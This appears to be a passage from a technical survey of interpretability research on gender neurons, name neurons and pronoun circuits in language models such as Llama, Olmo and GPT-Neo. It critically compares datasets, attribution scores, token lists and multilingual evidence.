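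To test more than two sentences, Yu and Ananiadou built CommonWords, a dataset with 100 words in each of five categories: traits, actions, professions, hobbies and colours. Each category has four templates, which produce pairs such as "The nurse is a man" and "The nurse is a woman". For each pair, they measured how unlikely each version was under the model.

Llama-7B assigned a higher probability to the masculine version in 80% to 94% of pairs, depending on the category. The lists include "nurturing" and "knitting" as well as "ambitious" and "gaming", so stereotypes about individual words can't explain most of this. The model seems to assign a higher probability to "man" than to "woman" in general, perhaps because "man" is more common in its training text. A neuron that contributes to many CommonWords predictions may therefore have little to do with stereotypes.

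Across 1,000 CommonWords cases, the ten neurons with the highest average scores ranked in the top 300 more than 60% of the time. For larger groups of top neurons, the share fell towards 30%. Some neurons matter for many prompts, but these figures alone don't show that those neurons are related to gender.

### Gender neurons and general neurons

Two of the neurons that consistently ranked near the top, neurons 7003 and 4090 in layer 2 of Llama-7B, are not gender neurons. They fire at the start token, which precedes the first word of every text. Llama computes the activations at each token from only that token and earlier ones, so their activations at the start token can't distinguish a sentence about a nurse from one about a guard.

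Yu and Ananiadou call these "general neurons" and suggest that they make common words more likely. Their activations are unusually large, their token lists show no clear theme, and they are all in layers 1 and 2. Switching off just these two cut accuracy in arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%, so they clearly matter for much more than gender. (The paper once calls this pair "gender neurons", apparently by mistake.)

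A gender neuron, by contrast, fires in response to words like "nurse" and "guard", and the sign of its activation depends on the word. Gender neurons and general neurons therefore differ partly in the positions at which they fire. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove the general neurons, because they contribute on nearly every prompt.

Yu and Ananiadou's final selection method excludes neurons that act mainly at the start token. It then switches off each of 150 candidates in turn, measures the effect on CommonWords and arithmetic, and keeps 50. Editing those 50 modestly reduced measured bias in Llama-7B. The selection is sensible for reducing bias, but it doesn't require a neuron to have a gendered token list, so a neuron in the final 50 isn't necessarily a gender neuron.

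### How GKnow builds its neuron sets

Veloso and Schütze's *GKnow* is broader. Every prompt pairs a cue with a word to predict, and each can be a pronoun, an explicit gender word, a first name, a lexically gendered noun or a stereotyped job or trait. Excluding pairs in which both are the same kind leaves 20 subsets.

The pronoun prompts include 30 tag questions, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", where the next word has to agree with the subject. Eleven more templates, such as "The sister laughed because", come from an earlier study. The prompts for gender words are questions such as "The gender of the nurse is? Answer:". Openings like "Mary is a" are meant to elicit lexically gendered nouns such as "mother". The prompts for stereotypes are openings like "The sister works as".

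The full dataset has 91,490 examples. Veloso and Schütze use a smaller version with 6,992 examples. They use 6,294 of these to find neurons and the other 698 to test the effects of removing them.

To score each neuron, they use a method called integrated gradients. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value, $m$, in 20 equal steps. At each step, it calculates how quickly the probability $P$ of the expected word changes, then averages the results and multiplies by $m$:

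$$\text{score} = \frac{m}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\frac{j}{20}\,m\right) \approx P(m) - P(0)$$

The approximation on the right holds because adding up a function's rate of change gives its total change. So the score is roughly how much probability the expected word would lose if this neuron alone were set to zero. Unlike Yu and Ananiadou's value score, it includes effects that pass through later layers. But it measures the probability of only one expected word, which is why grammatical neurons such as 5440 appear in sets meant to capture gender.

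The sets for lexically gendered nouns and stereotypes are less reliable. After "Mary is a", a model could continue in thousands of ways, and the average probability of the expected noun was at most 0.0004. For stereotyped words, it was at most 0.001.

Veloso and Schütze considered offering the model two choices instead, but the answer depended too much on the order of the choices. Olmo-7B's most likely answer was "male" when they asked whether doctors were typically "men or women", but "women" when they asked about "women or men".

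### How much the sets overlap

Each set contains the 100 highest-scoring neurons for one subset of prompts. Veloso and Schütze report how many neurons each pair of sets shares. In the table, the ranges within one kind compare sets that have different cues. The ranges for sharing with the pronoun sets cover every pairing, including those with the same cue:

| Word to predict | Shared within this kind, Llama-3.1-8B | Shared within this kind, Olmo-7B | Shared with pronoun sets, Llama-3.1-8B | Shared with pronoun sets, Olmo-7B |
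|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 40–70 | 76–90 | – | – |
| Explicit gender word | 22–57 | 48–76 | 5–12 | 20–28 |
| Lexically gendered noun | 12–20 | 48–71 | 4–10 | 20–31 |
| Stereotyped job or trait | 14–49 | 37–68 | 2–16 | 18–32 |

Two random sets of 100 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.02 neurons on average, so even an overlap of five is far above chance. But random neurons are a weak comparison, since some neurons, such as Yu and Ananiadou's general neurons, could contribute to almost any prediction. Comparing these sets with ones for prompts unrelated to gender, such as questions about capital cities, would show how much of the overlap is specific to gender.

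The neurons involved usually depend more on the word the model has to predict than on the cue. For pronouns, the set for gendered nouns like "sister" and the set for stereotypes like "nurse" share 70 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 84 in Olmo-7B. The models apparently use many of the same neurons to predict "she" whether the cue indicates gender by definition or by stereotype. This overlap helps explain why switching off neurons from a stereotype set can damage a model's predictions about sisters and uncles.

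The pronoun sets and the sets for words like "female" overlap much less, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because the prompts differ, rather than because the model stores the gender of pronouns separately from the gender of nouns. "Isn't" calls for a subject pronoun, while "Answer:" calls for a one-word reply. Neurons that deal with those differences would make the sets diverge even if the same neurons represented gender in both.

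Veloso and Schütze call a neuron "interpretable" if its top ten or bottom ten tokens include at least one gender-related term, counting every pronoun, name and gendered noun they used to build the dataset. This test is generous. If, hypothetically, 300 of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256 tokens counted as gender-related, a random selection of 20 tokens would pass nearly 5% of the time. The neurons in the table do much better than that, but being "interpretable" isn't strong evidence by itself.

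### Neuron 3114 in Llama-7B

The token list for neuron 3114 in layer 20 is mostly matching pairs, such as "mother" at the top and "father" at the bottom. This suggests that the neuron relates to gender rather than just family, since a family neuron would put both words at the same end.

In "The nurse is a", the neuron's activation is 1.09, so it promotes the feminine words. In "The guard is a", its activation is −0.03, so it hardly promotes the masculine ones. On this evidence, the neuron seems to promote feminine words and stay nearly off for masculine ones, even though its list has a clear masculine end.

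The position also affects how to read the list. The neuron acts on the prediction after "a", where "woman", "mother" and "sister" could all come next but "herself" could not, so the first token on the list, "herself", is almost irrelevant in this sentence. The six tokens at the bottom don't include "man", so the printed list doesn't show whether the neuron changes the odds between "woman" and "man", which is what the example is about.

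Two sentences also can't show why the neuron fires. Nurses differ from guards in more than their stereotyped gender, so a neuron that responded to caring or medical work would also have a higher activation for "nurse". Better tests would include "The widow is a" and "The male nurse is a". A neuron that responds to gender should have a high activation for the widow and a much lower one for the male nurse, while a neuron that responds to nursing should show the reverse.

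### Neuron 8077 in Olmo-7B

Neuron 8077 is in the last layer of Olmo-7B, where the plain projection should be most accurate. The tokens at the bottom of its list are clearly feminine, but those at the top are less clearly masculine. "Spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers" are associated with men, while "ico" is a word fragment and "ils" could be a fragment or the French masculine "they". "He" and "his" are missing. The list suggests that the neuron separates feminine words from other words and is only weakly associated with masculine ones.

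Veloso and Schütze describe the neuron as suppressing feminine pronouns and "woman". That is correct when its activation is positive, but a negative activation would promote those words. The neuron's place in the pronoun sets doesn't show which happens, because it could get a high score through positive activations, negative activations or both. A positive activation after "The uncle is nice, isn't" would help "he" by suppressing "she", while a negative activation after "The sister is nice, isn't" would promote "she" directly.

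The sets add to the token list by showing that the neuron contributes to pronoun predictions after all four kinds of cue, so it isn't specific to names or stereotypes. It also appears in the set for predicting gendered nouns after names, as in "Mary is a", although that is one of the less reliable sets.

Running the uncle and sister sentences and recording the sign of the activation would answer the main question in a few minutes. GLUScope could supply more examples, sorted by sign, but Gerstner and Schütze built it for OLMo-7B-0424, and *GKnow* names its model only as Olmo-7B. These may be different versions with different weights, so one would first have to check that neuron 8077 has the same token list in both.

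### Descriptions of what makes neurons fire

Other resources cover far more neurons but mostly describe their inputs. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to describe all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they collected the passages with the most positive and most negative activations and described the two groups separately. One neuron has strong positive activations on mentions of the East Coast and strong negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest. A neuron that responded to women with activations of one sign and to men with the other would show the same kind of split.

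This makes the database a natural complement to *GKnow*. The instruction-following version of Llama started from the base model, so neuron 13342 in layer 30 probably has a similar role in both. A description of each pole could show where the neuron promotes "him" and where it promotes "he". But the descriptions won't always be precise enough. They averaged 0.61 on a test sample, where 1 means predicting a neuron's activations perfectly, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert.

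Tigges and colleagues offer a similar atlas for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given their description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison was random text. That comparison is too easy for gender neurons, because the description "text about a person" would also do well, even for a neuron that fires only for women. A useful test would compare passages about women with otherwise identical passages about men.

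Descriptions of the same neuron can also differ. For neuron 1050 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small, one Neuronpedia user wrote "'who', 'they' and 'She'". Another description mentions pronouns in voting surveys, and an automatically generated one refers to people doing actions and expressing possession. All three involve people, but none is good evidence that this is a gender neuron.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

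Most gender-related pages on Neuronpedia are for sparse-autoencoder features, not neurons, but the tokens these features promote can still help interpret neurons. Feature 89412 at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B has the description "pronouns related to male individuals", yet Neuronpedia lists "/her", " or" and "/she" among the tokens it promotes most. The feature probably fires on "he" or "him" in phrases like "he/she" and "him or her", where a feminine pronoun comes next.

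According to Neuronpedia, a second feature fires on "he" and "she" but promotes "self", " own" and "selves". These also look like words or word pieces that often follow a pronoun. Neuronpedia shows that a GPT-2 small feature on a list called "Gender Features" promotes "she", " herself" and "girlfriend", along with fragments such as "acle" and "nery". Its tokens are clearly feminine, but they aren't enough to tell whether it fires on women, on "he/" or on something else.

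Similarly, a neuron that responds to "he" might promote "she". A search based on activations would classify it as masculine, while one based on token lists would classify it as feminine.

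## Name neurons, and how a name or noun leads to a pronoun

A first name can affect a pronoun only once it is in the text. Before that, the model has to predict the name, and the neurons it uses to do so may be quite different from those it uses to predict "she" a few words after "Mary".

### The "John" neuron

The clearest example of a neuron that promotes a name is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shone and Dunlap found that it adds "John" when the model recalls either of two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the name of the fourth Gospel's author.

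The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so "John" belongs at the bottom of its token list, where anyone reading only the top would miss it.

The neuron's automated description, from the database by Choi and colleagues, doesn't mention John either, probably because the neuron has to fire before the name appears to help predict it. It therefore fires on whatever words come earlier, and these have little in common between a text about password cracking and a text about the Gospels. A description of the neuron's inputs would have to list unrelated topics, even though one word is enough to describe its output.

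This neuron therefore looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but not when judged by what it adds. Tigges and colleagues favour the second approach, describing neurons mainly by the computation they perform and treating the similarity of the activating texts as secondary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector": the context determines when and how strongly it fires, but the vector it adds is always the same. They found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, so the John neuron seems typical in not doing so.

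The output description is also incomplete, because it doesn't show when the neuron adds "John". The neuron might fire before every "John" in English or only before a few famous ones, and two facts are too few to tell which. In the companion post, Shone and Dunlap choose neurons using each one's activating passages, automated description and J-lens list together, which would show both when this neuron fires and what it adds.

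### A gender or a string of letters

This neuron may simply promote the token "John". In the two facts, it adds the name both for the Gospel author, who is a man, and for John the Ripper, which is a piece of software. That gives little support for calling it a masculine neuron, even though John is a man's name.

Other prompts could distinguish the two possibilities. After "Olivia Newton-", the next word is "John" but the person is a woman, so if the neuron fires there, it is responding to the string. After "The author of the first Gospel is", the next word is probably "Matthew". A neuron for men's names, or for apostles, should also promote "Matthew", while a neuron for the string "John" should not.

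The token projection can also help, but it needs a correction. The unembedding row for "John" probably resembles the rows for "he" and "his" a little, because these words occur in similar texts. Any vector that promotes "John" will then promote masculine words slightly, whatever the neuron is for. To allow for this, one can split the vector $d$ that the neuron adds into a part along the row for "John" and a remainder $r$:

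$$d = a\,\hat w_{\text{John}} + r, \qquad G(d) = a\,G(\hat w_{\text{John}}) + G(r)$$

Here $\hat w_{\text{John}}$ is the row scaled to length one, and $G$ is the gender contrast score, which is negative for masculine vectors. Suppose $a$ is 0.8 and the row itself has a contrast of −0.5. Resemblance to "John" then accounts for −0.4. If the neuron's total is −0.42, almost nothing is left over and the neuron is about a name. If the total is −1, it favours masculine words well beyond what the name explains. (These numbers are invented.)

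A remainder of zero would mean that the neuron is exactly as masculine as the model's own vector for "John", not that it is free of gender, since part of that vector may well encode that John is a man.

This matters less for pronouns than it may seem, because a small push towards "he" has almost no effect at a position where a name is due. The neuron probably influences a later "he" mainly by making the model more likely to write "John", which the model then processes as input like any other word.

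Other units respond to the name after it appears. Neuronpedia has a sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 23 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B labelled "occurrences of the name 'John.'", and it describes a feature one layer earlier as responding to prominent Johns in religion and history. The second label would fit the Gospel author but hardly the password tool. Searching the catalogue for "John" would find both features, but searching the neuron descriptions would not lead to neuron 2760, which predicts the name.

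### How feminine is a first name?

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) measured how four open models represent 470 first names, ranging from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini.

They measured a direction in the model's vectors, which many neurons and attention heads may contribute to, and didn't look for individual neurons. They took an established list of gendered word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and dropped "Mary" and "John" so that no first name would help to define the direction. This left nine pairs. They collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word and also swapped each word for its counterpart, so every word had 6,000 contexts, over which they averaged the model's vectors for that word. The gender direction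 is the one that accounts for more of the variation within the pairs than any other. It accounted for 32% to 42%, depending on the model. For pairs of random words in Llama, the best direction accounted for 18%.

So far this shows only that the nine pairs share something. To check that the direction also works for names, An and colleagues put every name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and trained a simple classifier to guess whether the name belongs mostly to women or to men. The classifier was right 75.5% of the time when given Llama's whole vector for a name, and 75.2% of the time when given only the name's position along the gender direction. With a random direction, it did no better than chance.

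In OLMo, the single number did better than the whole vector, by 80.6% to 76.6%. This can happen even though the vector contains the number, because a classifier with thousands of inputs and only about 330 names to learn from will pick up a good deal of noise. In Mistral, the vector did better than the direction, by 74.0% to 67.8%, so one direction doesn't capture everything Mistral represents about the gender of names.

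An and colleagues then compared three quantities for each name: the share of women among its bearers in US Social Security records, its position along the gender direction, and the model's answer when asked whether the name is male or female. The answer is a probability, calculated from the logits of "male" and "female" alone. The correlations were as follows:

| Quantities compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
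|---|---|---|
| Share of women and the model's answer | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Share of women and the gender direction | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| The model's answer and the gender direction | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The models' answers match the statistics of names very well, and better than the gender direction would suggest. The direction accounts for about 35% of the variation in Llama's answers and 18% in Mistral's (the squares of the values in the last row). The rest must come from elsewhere in the model, or from differences between a name in a Wikipedia sentence and the same name in a direct question.

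### Names in context

The vector for a name also changes with the sentence around it. In one experiment, each prompt stated that a person had a certain job and then asked whether that person was male or female. The name appeared once before the job and once after it. The model can use the job only at the second mention, because tokens can't attend to later ones.

Compared with sentences that used "person" in place of a job, the second vector was more feminine after jobs that mostly women hold and more masculine after jobs that mostly men hold. The vectors for names that both women and men commonly have, such as Jody, shifted the most. Those for strongly gendered names shifted less, except in OLMo-7B. So two occurrences of "Jody" in the same sentence aren't interchangeable for anyone collecting the activations of a supposed name neuron.

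An and colleagues also tested whether the direction predicts biased behaviour. They removed the names and gendered pronouns from real biographies, inserted each of the 470 names in turn, and prompted the models for the person's occupation. They used 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, which made more than 3.5 million prompts per model. One biography describes someone who writes daily devotionals for sports fans. Llama's answer was "pastor" when the name was Luis, Logan or Jerre, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete.

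For each occupation, they computed two correlations. The first shows whether the model recognised the occupation more often under feminine names (positive) or masculine ones (negative). The second shows whether a name's position along the gender direction went with a higher or lower probability for the correct occupation. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Occupation | Women among the biographies | Feminine names and correct answers | Gender direction and probability |
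|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 93% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 91% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 45% | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Architect | 24% | −0.31 | 0.01 |
| Pastor | 24% | −0.55 | −0.65 |

For pastors, the direction and the behaviour agree. For architects, the model was biased but the direction didn't show it. For professors, the direction suggested a strong bias that didn't appear in the answers, perhaps because "professor" remained the most likely answer even when its probability fell. Over all 28 occupations, the two columns had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. An and colleagues conclude that the direction explains part of the bias but isn't reliable enough to detect it, which seems right. Gender is also hard to isolate by swapping names, because changing Luis to Margarete changes the person's likely age and ethnicity too.

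### Working back from "she" to the name

Correlations like these don't show how a name changes a later word. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, traced this effect in GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older open model with 24 layers, by working backwards from the pronoun.

Their starting point is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Leaving the normalisation aside, this difference corresponds to a fixed direction in the final residual stream, $g = w_{\text{she}} - w_{\text{he}}$, the same one that the contrast score uses for this pair of words. Suppose an attention head copies information from the name to the end of the sentence. It multiplies the stream at the name, $x$, by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds the result at the later position, scaled by how much attention it pays to the name. Its effect on the pronouns is then proportional to

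$$g \cdot (W_{OV}\,x) = (W_{OV}^{\top}\,g) \cdot x = y \cdot x$$

The vector $y$ is the direction that the head converts into a preference for "she". If the information passes through several heads, $y$ is calculated by multiplying by each head's matrix in turn. If it passes through a feed-forward block, Dunefsky and Cohan use the block's derivative as an approximation. The method needs almost no data, while an ordinary regression needed 60 training examples to do as well on pronoun prompts.

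The same calculation could also score neurons in early layers, where the plain projection is weakest, by taking the dot product of $y$ with a neuron's output vector instead of with the whole stream. In the invented two-coordinate model from the discussion of lenses, the neuron with the output vector (0, 1) had a score of zero for both pronouns, and a later layer added half of the second coordinate to the first. If an attention head does this, $g$ is (2, 0) and $y$ is (0, 1). The neuron's score is now 1, which equals the amount by which it ends up raising "she" over "he". This score describes one route through the model, while the J-lens averages over every route.

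In GPT-Neo, the calculation mostly picked out the right heads. Dunefsky and Cohan ranked all the heads by the length of $y$, which indicates how strongly a head could affect the pronoun. They then ran pairs of prompts, one with a male name and one with a female name, and replaced one head's contribution with its contribution from the other prompt. Three of the four heads with the longest vectors had the three largest effects. Replacing the contribution of head 14 in layer 17 changed the logit gap between "she" and "he" by 5.0 on average, which changes the odds by a factor of about 150. The exception was head 11 in layer 18, which had the longest vector but little effect. It may not attend to the name, and the calculation doesn't account for where a head attends.

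For these heads, the direction for "she" against "he" was almost the same as the direction for "her" against "him" (cosines between 0.94 and 0.99), which isn't very surprising given how similar the pronouns are.

### One feature for pronouns and jobs

After "My friend Jane is an excellent", a model is more likely to predict "nurse" than after the same sentence about Mike. Dunefsky and Cohan added up the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary", subtracted those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor", and traced the resulting difference back to the name.

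The important routes ran through head 6 in layer 6 and then head 1 in layer 9, sometimes after passing through the feed-forward block in layer 1. At the start of these routes, the direction for occupations and the direction for "she" versus "he" had a cosine similarity of 0.966, or 0.977 when the feed-forward block was included. The model apparently uses the same information about a name to predict both a pronoun and an occupation.

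Random vectors with 2,048 coordinates are the wrong baseline for this cosine, even though two of them would almost never have one so high. Each attention head in this model can read only 128 dimensions of the stream, so any two directions traced back through the same head must lie within those dimensions. If the head responds mainly to one thing, all directions traced through it will be similar. A good control would be to trace an unrelated difference, such as "red" against "blue", through the same two heads.

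Other evidence suggests that the shared direction is about gender. On 600 artificial prompts, the stream's match with this direction at the name accounted for 88% of the variation in the occupation score, and the equivalent figure for pronouns was 95%. Dunefsky and Cohan then ran about a million tokens of ordinary text through the model. The tokens that best matched the occupation direction were mainly women's names, such as "Rita", "Catherine" and "Mary", and the endings of longer ones, such as the "ine" in "Josephine". The tokens at the opposite extreme included "husband", "brother", "son", "his" and "male".

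The list contains words that the model has just processed, not words that the direction promotes, so it isn't a token projection. It is also lopsided, with names at the feminine end and mostly nouns at the masculine end. The name endings in it matter because, when the tokenizer splits a name, the name's gender may not be clear until the last piece. A search for name neurons that recorded activations only on first pieces would therefore miss much of the relevant activity.

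The finding fits the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B in *GKnow*, where many of the same neurons contribute to a pronoun whether the cue is "sister" or "nurse". It may also explain An and colleagues' biographies, in which changing the name was enough to change the job. But GPT-Neo is a small model from 2021, and Dunefsky and Cohan chose the occupation routes using a single pair of prompts. The mixed results for professors and architects in Llama suggest that newer models, at least, don't rely on gender in the same way for every job.

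### "The princess lost her crown"

The most detailed account of how a noun leads to a pronoun concerns the sentence "The princess lost her crown" in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. Its units are parameter subcomponents, not neurons. The difference is easiest to see in the down-projection matrix, which contains the output vectors of all the neurons in a layer. One can write it as a sum in two ways:

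$$W_{\text{down}} = \sum_k v_k\, e_k^{\top} \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each term in the left sum belongs to one neuron, where $e_k$ picks out the activation of neuron $k$ and $v_k$ is its output vector. Each term in the right sum is a subcomponent. It also adds one fixed vector, $U_c$, to the stream, but scaled by a weighted mixture of many neurons' activations, given by $V_c$. The method divides the other weight matrices in the same way, including those in attention, which has no neurons.

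Training selects subcomponents so that the model needs as few as possible for any given text and still works without the others. In the princess sentence, Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 subcomponents that matter for predicting "her" after "lost". They connected these into a graph by estimating how strongly each one directly affects the next. The two largest contributions to "her" come from separate pathways.

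In one pathway, two subcomponents in the feed-forward block of layer 0, the model's first layer, respond to "princess", and attention in layer 3, the last layer, carries the result forward to "lost". This attention generally copies information from the previous token, whether or not it concerns gender, and here the information is feminine. When the researchers removed the last subcomponent in this pathway from the full model, the model's top prediction changed from "her" to "his".

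The subcomponent that writes to the stream in layer 0 is also active on women's names and other text about women, so "Mary lost her crown" would probably use some of the same pathway. The subcomponent is also active in some unrelated contexts, particularly scientific ones, so even a method designed to find clean units didn't produce one here.

The other pathway starts at "lost". Subcomponents in layers 0 and 2 detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues say this pathway promotes object pronouns, but that description may be too narrow. The same subcomponents appear in their graph for "The prince lost his crown", where the pronoun is the possessive "his", not the object form "him". The princess sentence alone couldn't have shown this, because "her" is the same token in both uses.

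Together, the pathways supply the two facts that the prediction combines. A token projection would poorly represent the start of the feminine pathway, because the layer 0 subcomponent's output at "princess" leads to "her" only after attention transforms it.

### How complete is the graph?

To test whether the 150 subcomponents are enough, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the model's other subcomponents in three ways: first as completely as the importance scores allowed, then by random amounts, and finally by amounts chosen to do as much damage as possible (adversarial masking). The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 and gives "his" 0.512 in the prince sentence.

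| Sentence and graph | Others removed | Others removed by random amounts | Adversarial masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Princess, 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Prince, 160 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

With everything else removed, the 150 subcomponents give "her" a probability near 1, far higher than the full model does. The probability rises because the removed parts include some that favour other words, such as "the" or "his", so the increase isn't a sign of success. Under adversarial masking, the probability drops to 0.443. The prediction mostly holds, but some of the parts that the graph leaves out must still affect it.

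Bushnaq and colleagues found the graph with six subcomponents by asking only which parts are enough to predict "her" when the others are absent. The graph contains little more than the two pathways and is easy to understand, and it even works for "The lady lost her crown". But it fails completely under adversarial masking, because nothing in it counteracts the rest of the model. Experiments on neurons could mislead in the same way. If someone kept six gender neurons, set most of the others to zero and still got "her", that would show that the six can produce the pronoun, but not that the model normally produces it that way.

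It should be possible to draw a similar graph with neurons as the units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through feed-forward neurons. Every feed-forward step in such a graph would have a token list, though attention would still need separate treatment.

### Is "his" the default?

Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 appear at the same position in the prince graph. The prince graph lacks the feminine pathway but has no equally masculine pathway in its place. In the smallest graph for the prince, the subcomponents that lead from "prince" to "his" are active in text about both men and women, though more often men. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only the six subcomponents of this small graph, including the two that respond to "lost", the model predicted "his".

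They suggest that the model predicts a masculine pronoun unless something contradicts it. Removing a single feminine subcomponent changes "her" to "his", which is stronger evidence for this because it comes from the full model. The small prince graph fails under adversarial masking, as the small princess graph does.

If larger models also default to "he", they need a signal for "she" more than one for "he". We would then expect some neurons' token lists to have a masculine end that the model seldom uses. Neuron 3114 in Llama-7B may be one of these neurons, since it was strongly active for the nurse and nearly off for the guard.

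## Gender tokens in other languages

Three of the neurons that Veloso and Schütze found in Llama-3.1-8B have foreign pronouns among their top five tokens. Neuron 13342 in layer 30 has the German "ihn" and "ihm" alongside "him", and neuron 2183 in layer 28 has "ihn". Neuron 6390 in layer 30 has the Dutch "zijn" and the Czech "jeho" alongside "his". The foreign words match the English ones in grammar as well as meaning. English uses "him" for both direct and indirect objects, where German uses "ihn" and "ihm" respectively, and "zijn" and "jeho" are possessives like "his".

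All three neurons promote masculine words. The closest feminine example is neuron 17 in layer 11 of Llama-7B, whose list has "femme" in sixth place, but "femme" also occurs in English text. None of the ten lists from the two papers puts "she" next to "elle", "ella" or the Chinese 她.

Foreign tokens can also appear on a list by chance. Neuronpedia has a sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B whose top two tokens are "/she" and "/her", with scores of 0.16 and 0.15. The next tokens, with scores only slightly lower, are "oft", "ulk", the Vietnamese-looking "ạt" and the Turkish-looking "ayıp". The most suppressed tokens have scores of about the same size, so nothing on the list stands out. A feature at layer 11 of the instruction-following version responds to "she", "her" and "girl", according to Neuronpedia. It promotes " Lieutenant", the German " Mein" ("my"), the Vietnamese "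 nướng" ("grilled") and the Persian " خوب" ("good"), all with scores of 0.06. Because the vocabulary covers many languages, almost any vector will produce a multilingual list, so a foreign token is evidence only if its meaning fits the other tokens.

Chinese tokens are easy to miss on Neuronpedia. For example, a Qwen3-4B feature labelled "female gender" promotes the token 专门为 ("specially for"), which the page shows as "ä¸ĵéĹ¨ä¸º". The tokenizer works with bytes and the page displays each byte as a separate symbol, so a Chinese character usually appears as three symbols. Searching such a list for 她 ("she") or 他 ("he") won't find them, because they appear as "å¥¹" and "ä»ĸ".

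### Why translations share a list

A neuron with "she", "elle" and "ella" at the top of its list and "he", "il" and "él" at the bottom may represent gender independently of language, while other parts of the model determine the language. This would work because promoting a word from the wrong language barely changes the output probabilities when that word is already very unlikely. For example, suppose "elle" and "il" each have a probability of 0.3 in a French sentence, and "she" and "he" each have 0.001. If the neuron adds 1 to the logits of the feminine words and subtracts 1 from those of the masculine ones, "elle" rises to 0.61 and "il" falls to 0.08, but "she" only reaches 0.002.

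Spanish pronouns may also appear in the list more because of the vocabulary than because of the neuron. If the unembedding rows for "she" and "ella" are similar, any vector that promotes one will tend to promote the other. The calculation that separated the name "John" from masculinity can test for this. The English direction from "he" to "she" replaces the row for "John", and the contrast is the score of "ella" minus the score of "él". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron's output vector extends 2 units along the English direction and each unit contributes 0.6 to the Spanish contrast. The similarity of the rows then accounts for 1.2. A total of 1.3 would leave only 0.1 that is specifically Spanish, while a total of 3 would leave 1.8. A small remainder doesn't rule out a shared concept, since the rows may be similar because the model treats the two languages' pronouns alike.

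A third possibility is that the neuron learned from text that mixes languages, such as dictionaries, language lessons and bilingual conversations. After "she" in a vocabulary list, the next word might well be "ella", "elle" or "sie". A neuron that predicts translations would promote all of these even if it played no role in ordinary Spanish or French text.

The main tests use Spanish text that contains no English:

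| Test on Spanish-only text | Shared gender neuron | English neuron with similar rows | Neuron for bilingual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record its activation in matched sentences about women and men | differs by gender, as in English | no consistent difference | mostly inactive |
| Switch it off | "ella" loses ground to "él" where the context is feminine | little change | little change |
| Add its output vector to the stream | "ella" gains | "ella" gains | "ella" gains |

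Steering, the last test, can show that the foreign words on the list aren't just noise, but it can't distinguish between the three explanations because it bypasses the neuron's input. The other two tests show whether the model uses the neuron in Spanish.

The same sentences also need to be run in English, because a neuron's token list doesn't show which languages activate it. A model could have one neuron for women in Spanish text and another for women in English text, both with the same output vector. Their token lists would be identical and would mix the two languages, but each neuron would activate in only one of them. In a gated model, the activation must also have the same sign in both languages, or the neuron will promote "she" in one and "él" in the other.

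The J-lens that Shone and Dunlap use gives a better starting list for neurons in the middle layers, but if a lens is computed mostly from English text, it may underrate a neuron's effects in Spanish. Whether a shared neuron has one function or several is partly a matter of definition. Cammarata notes that the count depends on whether one groups together related idioms in two languages, and cares more about why the idioms share a neuron.

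### Tokens that mislead

The German "sie" can mean "she", "her", "they" or "them". It can also mean "it" when referring to a grammatically feminine noun, such as the word for lamp, and the capitalised "Sie" is the polite "you". If "sie" appears on a neuron's list with "they" and "them", the neuron probably promotes plurals. If it appears with "she" and "elle", the neuron probably promotes feminine words. The German "ihr" doesn't help distinguish these cases because it can mean "her", "their" or a plural "you".

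German "sie" can mean "she" or "they", but when the verb comes first, it can show which is meant. A "sie" that follows "Anna war müde. Dann ist" ("Anna was tired. Then is") must be singular, while one that follows "Die Männer waren müde. Dann sind" ("The men were tired. Then are") must be plural. A neuron for feminine pronouns should therefore promote "sie" only in the first case, and a plural neuron only in the second.

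The Spanish "la" is usually the article before a feminine noun, which need not refer to a female person, as in "la mesa" ("the table"). It is also an object pronoun, so "la vi" can mean "I saw her" or "I saw it". French and Italian spell their feminine article the same way, so all three articles may share a single row of the unembedding matrix. A neuron that promotes "la" and "una" probably relates to grammatical gender. One that instead promotes "ella" ("she"), "mujer" ("woman") and "hija" ("daughter") is more likely to relate to women.

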